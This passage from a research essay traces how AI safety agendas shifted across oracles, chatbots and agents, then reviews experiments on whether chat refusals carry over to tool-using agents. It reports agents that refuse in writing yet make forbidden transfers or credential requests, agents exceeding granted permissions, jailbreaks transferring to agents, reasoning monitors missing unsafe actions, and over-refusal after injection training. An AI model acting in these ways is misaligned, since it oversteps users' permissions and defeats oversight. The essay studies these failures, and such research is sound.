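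Debate probably survived in part because it makes few assumptions about how people will use the AI. It needs only two systems that can argue, a judge and something to argue about. It also had a persistent advocate in Irving, who took the idea from OpenAI to DeepMind, left for the AI Security Institute in December 2023, according to *Reflections on AISI*, and more recently set out to start a nonprofit. The nonprofit seems to be Sequent, although Reed (2026), who interviewed Irving in June, calls it Resolution. If Irving had lost interest in 2019, the history of debate might look more like that of impact penalties.

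Research on debate has continued, though it has not yet succeeded. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. For example, a judge who trusts confident speakers may do worse after hearing a confident liar. Oracle researchers had earlier raised the same worry about persuasion. The second debater was supposed to guard against it, but that works only if pointing out the judge's bias is enough to overcome it.

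| Line of work | Original form | Outcome | Stated reason for the decline | What later work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Any highly capable agent | Ended at MIRI in 2024; continues in smaller groups | Progress too slow for the time left | Kosoy's theory, at ALTER's sister project |
| Impact penalties | Reward-trained agent | Dormant after 2020; revived on a small scale by 2026 | Side effects of conversation hard to measure | The penalty and the gridworlds, in research papers; company permissions come from computer security |
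| Safe exploration | Reward-trained agent | Dormant for chatbots; the problem returned with agents | None announced | Practice environments and human approval, perhaps reinvented |
| Containment | Oracle | Absorbed into computer security and AI control | Barriers not enough by themselves | The goal, but not the special oracle designs |
| Shutdown and corrigibility | Goal-directed agent | Revived since 2024 | No design met every requirement | The 2015 theory and gridworlds, by Thornley; only the prediction, in tests of language models |
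| Debate | AI systems that answer questions | Continued throughout | No decline | The original method, with language models as debaters |

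## Did expectations about deployment cause the shifts?

Researchers who expected chatbots studied honesty, and those who expected agents studied off-switches. Their expectations may have led to this research, but the history would look similar if they had worked on whatever models they could get, or on whatever they could get funded.

Expectations caused the shifts if safety researchers with the same models, money and employers would have chosen other problems had they expected people to use AI differently. Nobody can test that by experiment, but this explanation and its four main rivals predict different orders of events.

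| Explanation | Predicted order | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deployment | A forecast, then new research, then the product | Research changes only after the product is on sale |
| Available models | A new kind of model, then a shift across all AI research at once | Groups with the same models choose different problems |
| Funding and hiring | Grants and jobs, then papers a year or more later | Papers multiply before the money arrives |
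| Beliefs about timelines | A shorter forecast, then a move from slow work to quick work, whatever the form | Slow work holds steady |
| Commercial interest | A product, then research on it, mostly by the company that sells it | Companies neglect the effects of their own products |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A funder may pay for work on agents because it expects agents to be deployed, in which case the expectation affects research through funding. Beliefs about when very capable AI will arrive are also hard to separate from beliefs about what form it will take, since anyone who expects it within three years probably expects developers to build it from today's language models.

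### What the conference papers show

Silva and Oduro (2026) counted safety papers by topic and year in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats harm to Black communities. They used a language model to identify safety papers and sort them by topic, based on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the period.

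The biggest change in growth came between 2023 and 2024. Conference papers often appear half a year after submission, so this is roughly when one would expect a response to ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

The mix of topics changed as well. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers tried to understand how models work, and by 2025 most tried to attack or constrain them. Silva and Oduro link this to the deployment of chat models, and write that agent foundations "almost disappeared". Multiplying each share by the year's total gives a different impression:

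| Topic | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | 55.9% | about 19 | 32.5% | about 417 |
| Attacking or constraining models | 18% | about 6 | 60% | about 769 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | about 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |

Agent foundations went from about six papers in the first year to about eight in the sixth, with about six a year in between and 37 in total. Its share fell because other topics grew faster. Work on understanding models lost over 40% of its share even though its output grew about twentyfold.

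The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences held steady. It should have fallen if new expectations had driven people out of the field. The newcomers worked on other topics, so the main question is why well over a thousand additional papers a year were about language models. MIRI's theorists did stop working on agent foundations, because they thought the work was too slow for the time left, but conference proceedings are a poor record of what they did. The study leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and much of the argument about oracles, tools and agent foundations took place on internet forums.

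The 2020 shares are also sensitive to small changes because they are based on only 34 papers. Reclassifying one paper changes a share by three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. A second language model agreed with the first on the broad topic of 85% of the papers it checked. After correcting for chance, the two models agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper. The label "constraining" is broad, since it includes training from human feedback, which makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer.

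The definition of safety matters most. Silva and Oduro count research as safety research if it concerns highly capable systems that might be misaligned, misused or out of control. They put work on the robustness of narrower systems and on cautious forms of reinforcement learning in other categories. A 2020 paper on how a robot can learn without breaking things would probably not count, so these figures can't show whether that kind of work declined.

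*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences. Silva and Oduro matched many of these to their own data. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro had classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

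*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a third definition and gives a different picture. It reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. Safe reinforcement learning formed one of four main clusters, and most of those studies used simulated environments. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data. So nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, a broad search of the indexed literature still found mostly older problems. This is partly because peer review is slow and the review left out forum posts. But safe exploration, which had become marginal for people working on chatbots, was clearly still an active topic elsewhere.

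### Researchers used the models they could get

If safety researchers simply study available models, their topics should change at about the same time as everyone else's. For comparison, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers of all kinds from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

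This strongly supports the simplest rival explanation. Most of those papers had nothing to do with safety. Researchers studied a capable new kind of model because it had become available, and they needed no theory of how people would use AI. Safety research grew rapidly in the same years.

The general rush doesn't explain all of the growth, though. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on language models multiplied by about four and safety papers by eight. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of conferences, but something was drawing people to safety in particular.

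A decline in reinforcement learning research also doesn't explain why safety researchers moved away from reward-trained agents. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on reinforcement learning rose every year, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, so someone who gave up gridworlds in 2021 was leaving a growing field. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which probably accounts for some of the later growth.

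AI researchers in general came late to language-model agents, and safety researchers were no slower than the rest. The keywords for these agents appeared on one paper in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 51 in 2025.

The availability of language models explains the shifts least well for the researchers who moved first. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019. DeepMind's paper on chatbots, which tied its priorities to expected timing and demand, came out in March 2021, and Anthropic's programme followed that December. All of this work required a suitable language model, but many other researchers could have used GPT-2 in 2019, and most of them waited until after ChatGPT. The early researchers' stated expectations about deployment are a plausible reason they started sooner.

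### What companies sell and what they publish

Companies might also study what they sell. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The papers were published from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on the safety of agents was "notably absent", despite a recent boom in their use.

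The dates suggest that this research followed products. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one of the field's annual surveys, dates the arrival of "agency" to October 2024. OpenAI published a safety report on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. The companies had therefore begun to offer agents before they published much on agent safety. The surge in papers on agents that Staufer and colleagues counted came later in 2025.

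The absence partly results from how Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers. They put each paper in only one category and assigned deception, power-seeking and reward hacking to alignment, although all three matter for agents. Their search terms, such as "language model" and "transformer", would also have missed most earlier work on reward-trained agents. And they could count only what companies made public. They cite a report that Google DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons, so some work on agents may be unpublished.

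Strauss and colleagues also quote a 2025 report on criminal uses of Anthropic's models, in which the company described operations that ran partly on their own and said it expected more of them "as agentic AI systems improve". They object that this misuse had not led to a proportionate investment in research on safeguards for models in use. If they are right, a company can clearly foresee a form of deployment without making its safety a research priority, which counts against any simple claim that expectations steer research.

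The commercial explanation also fits the same data poorly. A company that studied what it sold would presumably study how its products affect customers, but only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted eight company papers on misinformation and 53 from the universities, although the universities published only a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall. They found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

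They suggest that companies have good reasons not to publicise harm that might lead to lawsuits or regulation. They also blame ideas about existential risk for directing attention to the model itself and away from its surroundings. A better commercial explanation would be that companies study what makes a product fit to sell. This accounts well for training from human feedback, because customers want a helpful assistant and nobody wants to sell one that insults them. It explains less well why companies pay for work on deception by models that don't yet exist.

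OpenAI's own language gives a longer record. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Some of their counts are:

| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
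| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |

Such tables can mislead a quick reader because a word's meaning can change. In 2017, "policy" was mostly a technical term for the rule by which a reward-trained agent chooses its actions, but by 2023 it often meant rules for users or proposals for governments. Use of the word surged twice, and the decline in between is consistent with the company's shift from reinforcement learning to language models. The small peak for "safety" in 2019 is partly due to Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of tests for safe exploration.

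Use of "alignment" jumped in 2022. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT that January and released ChatGPT only at the end of November, so the chatbot probably came after much of the increase. But customers were already paying OpenAI to use GPT-3 before the increase. Use of "safety" and "risk" surged in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was a mass product and governments were taking notice.

Wilfley and colleagues report raw word totals, which rise when a company publishes more. More publishing can't fully explain the changes, because "alignment" became less common in 2023 while "safety" became six times more common. Still, the words come from OpenAI's website, so they show how the company presented its work, and only indirectly what its researchers were doing.

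### Money, jobs and deadlines

The annual surveys are the best public record of who was working on what. Gavin, a co-author of the first one, wrote in 2023 that over the previous five years "the live agendas have changed completely". This fits the turn to language models, but it is a close observer's impression rather than a measurement.

The surveys are hard to compare because their categories keep changing. In 2023 the four categories were understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. By 2025 the main division was between methods that examine a model's internals and methods that don't. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the 2025 edition gave tests of models their own top-level section and added a section called "Multi-agent First". The multi-agent section is some evidence of rising interest in groups of agents, but the editors could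 also have added it because they noticed older work.

The surveys had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The editors attribute the increase to having "looked harder" and to growth in the field, which they estimate at about 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have become 288 in two years, so most of the increase reflects a more thorough search.

The staffing figures are guesses, but useful ones. Gavin estimated that 13 people at ARC Evals (now METR) and about 50 elsewhere worked on testing what models can do in 2023, with about $20 million in funding in addition to new government money. A year later the estimate was over 100 people, with funding from "basically everyone". The estimate for training models on human feedback and similar methods was roughly 1,000 people in both years, funded almost entirely by industry. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put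 the number working on such training at more than 500. Nobody reported hundreds of departures, so the lower figure probably comes from a different way of counting.

Smaller and more mathematical groups also received money. Timaeus received about $145,000 according to the 2023 survey and $700,050 according to the 2024 one. Simplex, which works on the mathematics of prediction, received $74,000. These sums are far smaller than the salaries of 1,000 people in industry.

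The money went overwhelmingly to language models, but the figures don't show that funding shifted before research did. The hiring for model tests came before the jump in conference papers in 2024, as we would expect if funding caused the shift. But it also came after GPT-3, and most of it may have come after ChatGPT, so the funders could have been reacting to the same models as the researchers. The surveys list who funded an agenda, but not their reasons. A call for proposals from before agents were on sale that gave agents as the reason for a grant would be much better evidence than the grant's size.

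Company statements are also patchy. The 2025 survey lists public alignment agendas for Anthropic and Google DeepMind but none for OpenAI. It also suggests that executives may control research less closely than outsiders assume, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." If that is accurate, even a clear forecast from executives might have little influence on what a company's safety researchers choose to work on.

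Changing beliefs about timelines best explain a different move, out of technical research and into policy. The 2024 survey notes that MIRI had become a policy organisation and that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had made governance its top recommendation after four years of recommending technical safety. Believing that time is short is a reason to make that move, whatever form of deployment people expect. By 2025, leaders of the big AI companies were giving dates for fully automated AI research that ranged from mid-2027 to 2035.

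Short timelines also give researchers everywhere a reason to drop slow theoretical work. They hurt such work at MIRI, but researchers kept publishing a handful of conference papers on agent foundations, and some mathematical groups grew. One possible reason is that people who expect AI to do much of the research can value theory even if they think timelines are short. Another is that academics don't all share MIRI's forecasts.

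### Which shifts came before deployment

Research on oracles and tools came well before the systems it was about. When Armstrong, Karnofsky and their critics were arguing in 2012, nobody could study a superintelligent oracle, nobody was selling one and there was little money in the subject. Of the four rival explanations, only beliefs about timelines could have had much influence, and those give no reason to study oracles rather than agents. The main influence must have been what people expected others to build, or hoped they would.

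The evidence is mixed on whether expectations about deployment caused the turn to reward-trained agents. Amodei and colleagues said they expected AI systems to gain autonomy, and few autonomous systems were in use outside research in 2016. But several of them worked at companies that were already training reward-driven agents, so they were also studying systems that existed at the time. Agents did become common ten years later, as language models that use software.

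A few researchers turned to chatbots early, and most followed after ChatGPT was released. The methods that made ChatGPT possible came partly from safety research published between 2017 and 2022, so in this case, unusually, the research helped bring about the deployment it expected. It therefore makes little sense to ask which simply followed the other.

Some groups, mostly outside the companies, were also preparing for language-model agents before most people had used one. Gavin lists work on autonomy among the outputs of model testers in 2023, and also lists about ten people working on AI control at Redwood Research. The 2024 survey includes AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, and RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts at research engineering. The companies' published work came later, and the Singapore agenda on agents came after a series of incidents.

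Conference counts include little of this early work. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on control in six years, while the 2024 survey described a continuing turn towards control and away from alignment. Someone relying on the proceedings would conclude that almost nobody had prepared for models that work against their developers.

For internal deployment, Redwood's research was also available well before OpenAI's current barriers, but the company strengthened its barriers only after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

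Expectations about deployment therefore most plausibly influenced small groups that moved early. Available models and commercial products better explain most of the papers. But even the influence on early groups may look larger in hindsight than it was. If twenty groups make different guesses about how people will use AI, one may well be right by luck, and historians will later credit it with foresight. A fair test would also count the groups that prepared for something else, but many of those left no papers.

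## Does safety work carry over from one form to another?

A wrong guess about deployment does little harm if the resulting work is useful anyway. Suppose a research programme is worth 100 if AI arrives in the form it was meant for and 100 × *t* if it doesn't, where *t* is the degree of transfer. A wrong guess reduces the programme's value by 10 if *t* is 0.9 and by 90 if *t* is 0.1. In the first case, the long arguments about oracles, tools and agents mattered less than they seemed to.

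Yudkowsky's claim that a tool and an agent share most of their parts suggests that *t* is high, especially for a chatbot and an agent built on the same model. But developers have mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, where a model refuses by writing a sentence. This training may not teach a model when to withhold a command while acting as an agent.

A behaviour learned in chat may fail in an agent even though the training method would work if developers applied it again to the agent's own tasks. Most experiments so far have tested whether behaviours carry over, so they may make the methods look worse than they are.

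### Refusals in the first agents

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar et al. (2025) tested models trained to refuse harmful requests as agents that use a web browser, on 100 harmful behaviours. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), direct requests for harmful behaviour succeeded 12% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o in chat and 74% of the time when the same model ran a browser. When people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours, and an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview pursued 63.

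Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, made a standard test for the problem. They wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and varied them to make 440. Each task needs two to eight simulated tools. An agent earns partial credit for each part it gets right, so one that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. According to the survey, Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% without any jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that a jailbreak template written for chatbots worked on agents after minor changes, so this attack carried over more easily than the defences did.

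AgentHarm has no matching chat version, however. A high score could mean that refusals failed to carry over, or that the model would have been just as obliging in conversation. Some more recent figures allow a rough comparison. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) give the share of harmful requests that each model went along with:

| Model | In chat | On AgentHarm |
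|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, with extended reasoning (November 2025) | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1, without it | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 30% |

Between the two releases, Grok's refusals improved in chat but got worse on AgentHarm. However, the two tests use different requests, and an automated audit found a much smaller gap for Grok 4.20, which cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios and 18% of agent scenarios. In the same audit, Grok 4.1 cooperated more often in chat (33%) than in agent scenarios (24%). xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, drops AgentHarm and reports other tests, including one in which the model complied with 1.0% of attacks spread over long interactions. The published scores therefore don't show a clear trend.

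### The same request with and without tools

A better experiment tests the same model on the same requests, both as a chatbot and as an agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) did this with a simulated bank, whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received five types of request, none of them an attack. Each model handled 50 requests of each type under three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. In the chatbot condition, the model could only reply. In the two agent conditions, it could also make transfers, and the software blocked prohibited transfers in one condition and let them through in the other.

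In chat, a typical response to a request for a $2,000 transfer was that it exceeded the limit. With tools, the model made two transfers of $1,000, or tried to send the full amount. These are the shares of agent runs in which the model broke the rules or tried to:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
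| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Llama's advice in chat never broke the rules, so the contrast with its actions as an agent is stark. Yu and colleagues also report cases in which an agent wrote a refusal and made the prohibited transfer anyway. The paper's abstract says both models complied perfectly in chat, but Mistral's chat advice broke the rules in 18% of emergencies, as often as its actions did when it had tools.

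Yu and colleagues also conclude that blocking hides a lot of bad behaviour, because Llama attempted a violation in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed one in only 41%. That inference is doubtful, because the gap may only reflect how many runs had blocking switched on. The second figure is exactly half the first, as we would expect if Llama attempted violations equally often in both agent conditions and the software blocked them in half of the 100 runs.

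The bank experiment covers one task and two fairly old models. In October 2026 Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and counted how often the matching request led to an unsafe tool call:

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
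|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

In four of the five models, most refused requests did not lead to an unsafe call. But some of that safety came from not calling tools at all. Command R used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts for agents also named particular tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the wording the same.

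Newer and larger models show a related failure. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave tools to six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and collected 17,420 results. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases. Claude did so in about 7% of its written refusals. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but mostly because it didn't use the tools at all. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

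Their scoring is strict. In most subject areas, a model failed if it used any tool that could open sensitive data, even if it opened a record and then declined to reveal it. Still, a written refusal is poor evidence that the model did nothing harmful. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that about a third of the harmful tool calls in its tests came with a genuine refusal in the same turn.

An agent's safety also depends on how much freedom it has. VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's own figures, resistance to prompt injection is strongest in narrow, constrained uses and weakest in broad, autonomous ones. A single safety score for a model can hide that difference.

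### Permissions instead of refusals

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, June 2026) argued that these failures come from using the wrong kind of safety measure. A bomb recipe is harmful whoever reads it, so a model can prevent the harm by not writing it. But whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user allowed, which may not appear in the command.

Let *A* be the powers the user has granted, and auth(*a*) the powers that action *a* uses. Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it does what the user wanted, if no attacker is steering it, and if

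auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*,

meaning that it uses no power outside the grant. Suppose a buyer asks the hospital's purchasing agent to find one invoice and gives it permission to search the invoice folder. The agent could search that folder or the buyer's entire mailbox. Either way it finds the invoice, and a test that records only whether the agent helped with a harmless request gives full marks for both.

Their evidence comes from three of their own earlier studies:

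- **Single prompts.** Models trained to reject prompt injection learned surface patterns. One word associated with attacks could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by up to 50%.
- **Many-step agents.** After such training, models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They were also easier to exploit in some ways. When an attack avoided the usual warning words, one trained model deleted a user's account 78% of the time, while the original refused.
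- **Ordinary use.** Frontier models without this training took more power than they needed. They kept to the minimum from start to finish in fewer than 15% of requests, partly because broad tools often require fewer details than narrow ones and so are easier to call.

Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make actions safe, because the model never sees the information that determines whether an action is safe. They would rely on least privilege, with separate software checking every action against the permissions the user has granted. Developers could then remove some of the safety training.

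The diagnosis seems too strong. A developer can write the user's permissions into the prompt. In the bank experiment, both models were given the transfer limit and still broke it, so missing information can't explain the failure. Models can also make some use of such information. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a reminder to check that each action was authorised, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude.

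Training sometimes helps as well. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small pilot that trained models on written refusals alone, with no tool calls in the data. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls fell and harmless behaviour was preserved. Of three other models, one produced garbled tool calls and two stopped using tools even for harmless requests, much as Li and Zhao would predict. Each result comes from a single training run.

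xAI trained Grok 4.20 partly by lowering its reward for misconduct, and in the company's audit the rate at which the model worked against its user was 14%, down from 22% for Grok 4.1. The same documents also show the success rate of prompt injections rising from 5% or less to 33%, so progress on one kind of misconduct doesn't guarantee progress on another. OpenAI's models have improved under attack. Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, run models as agents against attackers who adapt. On their scale from 0 to 1,000, where lower is safer, GPT-5 scored 221, GPT-5.2 scored 136 and GPT-5.5 scored 92 in August 2026. They research security for the company Snyk, and the scores don't reveal how much of the improvement came from safety training.

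The evidence supports Li and Zhao's remedy better than their diagnosis. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 through four scenarios, ten times each. Without special precautions, the agent behaved unsafely in 40% to 100% of runs, for example by opening a command line when it only needed to read and write files. Simple limits, such as removing unneeded tools and hiding passwords, substantially reduced the unsafe behavior. The experiment is small, but Cartagena and Teixeira found something similar with six models. Under neutral instructions, software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how often the models *tried* to make forbidden calls, which is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

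Permission checks can also miss harmful requests. One AgentHarm task is to find a seller of forged passports and email an order. An office assistant may well have permission to search the web and send email, so a permission check would approve every step. Catching the misuse requires recognising what the email is for, which is the sort of judgement refusal training tries to teach.

A separate filter can judge requests instead of the agent's own model. In one set of results in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 60% of tasks ended in refusal, and a filter had blocked two-thirds of those before the model could decide. Such a filter sits outside the model, as Li and Zhao want, but it judges content rather than permissions. An agent probably needs safety training, a content filter and a permission system, and the evidence gives little support for removing safety training once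 a permission system is in place.

### Methods that moved between forms

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has carried over better for detecting problems than for preventing them. Earlier research on chatbots found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Researchers compute this pattern by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. They can then measure how strongly the pattern appears when the model reads a new request.

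Gupta and colleagues took that measurement as models were about to choose an action, and compared it with the tool calls that followed. The refusal pattern was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weak pattern predicted an unsafe call in all five. Given one request that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the measurement would rank the pair correctly between 76% and 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to help a monitor pick out actions for closer inspection, but not to be the only basis for a decision.

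Controlling the models this way was much harder. When Gupta and colleagues restored the pattern to its strength in chat, only 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls became safe in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% did, but almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. Strengthening the pattern enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also prevented 87% to 90% of harmless ones. The pattern seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

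Learning from human feedback began with simulated robots and games, moved to chatbots and has now returned to agents. A person can compare two short replies quickly, but an agent's work may run to hundreds of actions, and a single harmful one is easy to miss. For Grok 4.20, xAI had a language model judge how serious the misconduct in a run was and reduced the reward accordingly. For Grok 4.6, xAI lists human feedback alongside automatic checks and grading by other models. The central idea has carried over, since developers still train on judgements of behaviour. But fewer of those judgements come from people, and an agent could learn whatever misconduct the judging model fails to detect.

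A newer approach is to monitor the reasoning that models write before they act. Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that this would often have given some warning. In 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, Claude identified the risk or the attempted manipulation in its reasoning and then went ahead.

A monitor that looks only for bad intentions could still miss these cases. In one, Claude rejected the manipulation in its reasoning, resolved to follow good security practice, and assumed that access controls would stop anything improper. It then requested four secret credentials. Because the stated intention was fine, a monitor for agents has to compare the reasoning with the action that follows. The case also shows a problem with relying wholly on outside checks, because Claude justified going ahead by assuming that such checks existed.

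These counts are approximate because a program sorted the reasoning by keywords. Only two of the six models exposed their reasoning, and written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier research in which models used hints to reach an answer but mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

### How well each kind of work has carried over

The grades below are judgements based on these experiments and the history of each line of work. They are listed roughly in order from theory through training methods to tests. "Well" means that people have applied the work to a new form of AI without having to rebuild it.

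| Kind of work | How well it has carried over | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of goal-directed agents | Partly. Its prediction about shutdown led to tests of language models, but the mathematics has seldom produced a usable method | Weak. The shutdown results have a plausible rival explanation |
| Special oracle designs | Poorly. They don't suit open-ended conversation or software work | Weak. Hardly anyone has tried |
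| Containment and permissions | Well, though most of the methods came from computer security | Fairly strong. Experiments and everyday use agree, but barriers have failed in practice |
| Interpretability | Well for detecting unsafe actions, poorly for preventing them | Moderate. The direct comparison covers five open models |
| Learning from feedback, as a method | Well, once developers found ways to judge whole runs | Strong that it trains capable agents, weaker that it makes them safe |
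| Refusals learned in chat | Partly, and very unevenly between models | Strong that gaps exist. Their size in the newest models is uncertain |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Fairly well, if the monitor also checks actions | Weak to moderate. Reasoning can be hidden or incomplete |
| Gridworld tests | Partly. Researchers have rewritten the puzzles as text for language models | Weak. The puzzles are far simpler than real work |
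| Tests of chat refusals | Poorly as a guide to agents. The requests are reusable if researchers score actions as well as words | Strong. Several teams found unsafe actions despite refusals |

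## Should research portfolios insure against the wrong form?

A funder who hedges pays for work that will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how much work on the expected form would help with other forms. Experiments have so far measured this only roughly.

Whether to insure also depends on what the funder is unsure about. The same language model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, so a funder may doubt that AI will mostly act as an agent but still be quite confident that developers will keep building it from language models. Several organisations that speak of hedges or portfolios are referring to something other than deployment form.

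### The case for each position

One reason to concentrate on language-model agents is that companies are deploying them now, and some agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. Researchers can also test safeguards on real agents, which they can't do for a form that doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly makes a related assumption, that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. It also assumes that capability won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow steadily. If both assumptions hold, researchers should get some warning before a very different kind of system overtakes the ones they study.

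Short timelines strengthen the case for concentrating on the expected form of AI, for two reasons given in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Less time rules out research that is slow to produce results, and it makes advanced AI more likely to resemble the machine learning of 2017. Research on some other form is then less likely to be needed or to be ready in time. The philosopher Toby Ord, who favours a balanced portfolio, agreed in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

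When hundreds of researchers rely on the same assumptions, a single false one would affect all of their work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists what people have to believe if they expect feedback training to be enough, including that language models might scale to AGI, that progress is generally smooth, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at its first attempt.

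In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave what is probably the best argument for spreading the effort. Nine years earlier, there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network behind them. If AI transforms the world in 2035 rather than 2028, it may come from different companies using different technology, so Ord is wary of approaches tailored to the details of today's world. Ord doesn't single out language models, but the criticism clearly applies to a field that studies little else, even if nobody can say what might replace them.

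Ord also shows the problem with planning only for the most likely case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting that transformative AI will come early, gives it a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term would ignore 65% of the probability. Similarly, language-model agents could be the most likely form of advanced AI in ten years and still have less than a 50% chance.

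Other researchers prefer not to guess what form AI will take. MIRI (2016) described its general research as agnostic about when AI would match human reasoning and whether it would look like current machine learning. That research started with the problems people understood least. Amodei and colleagues also hoped for widely applicable results, but from experiments on existing systems. In a passage MIRI quoted, they expected such work to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks".

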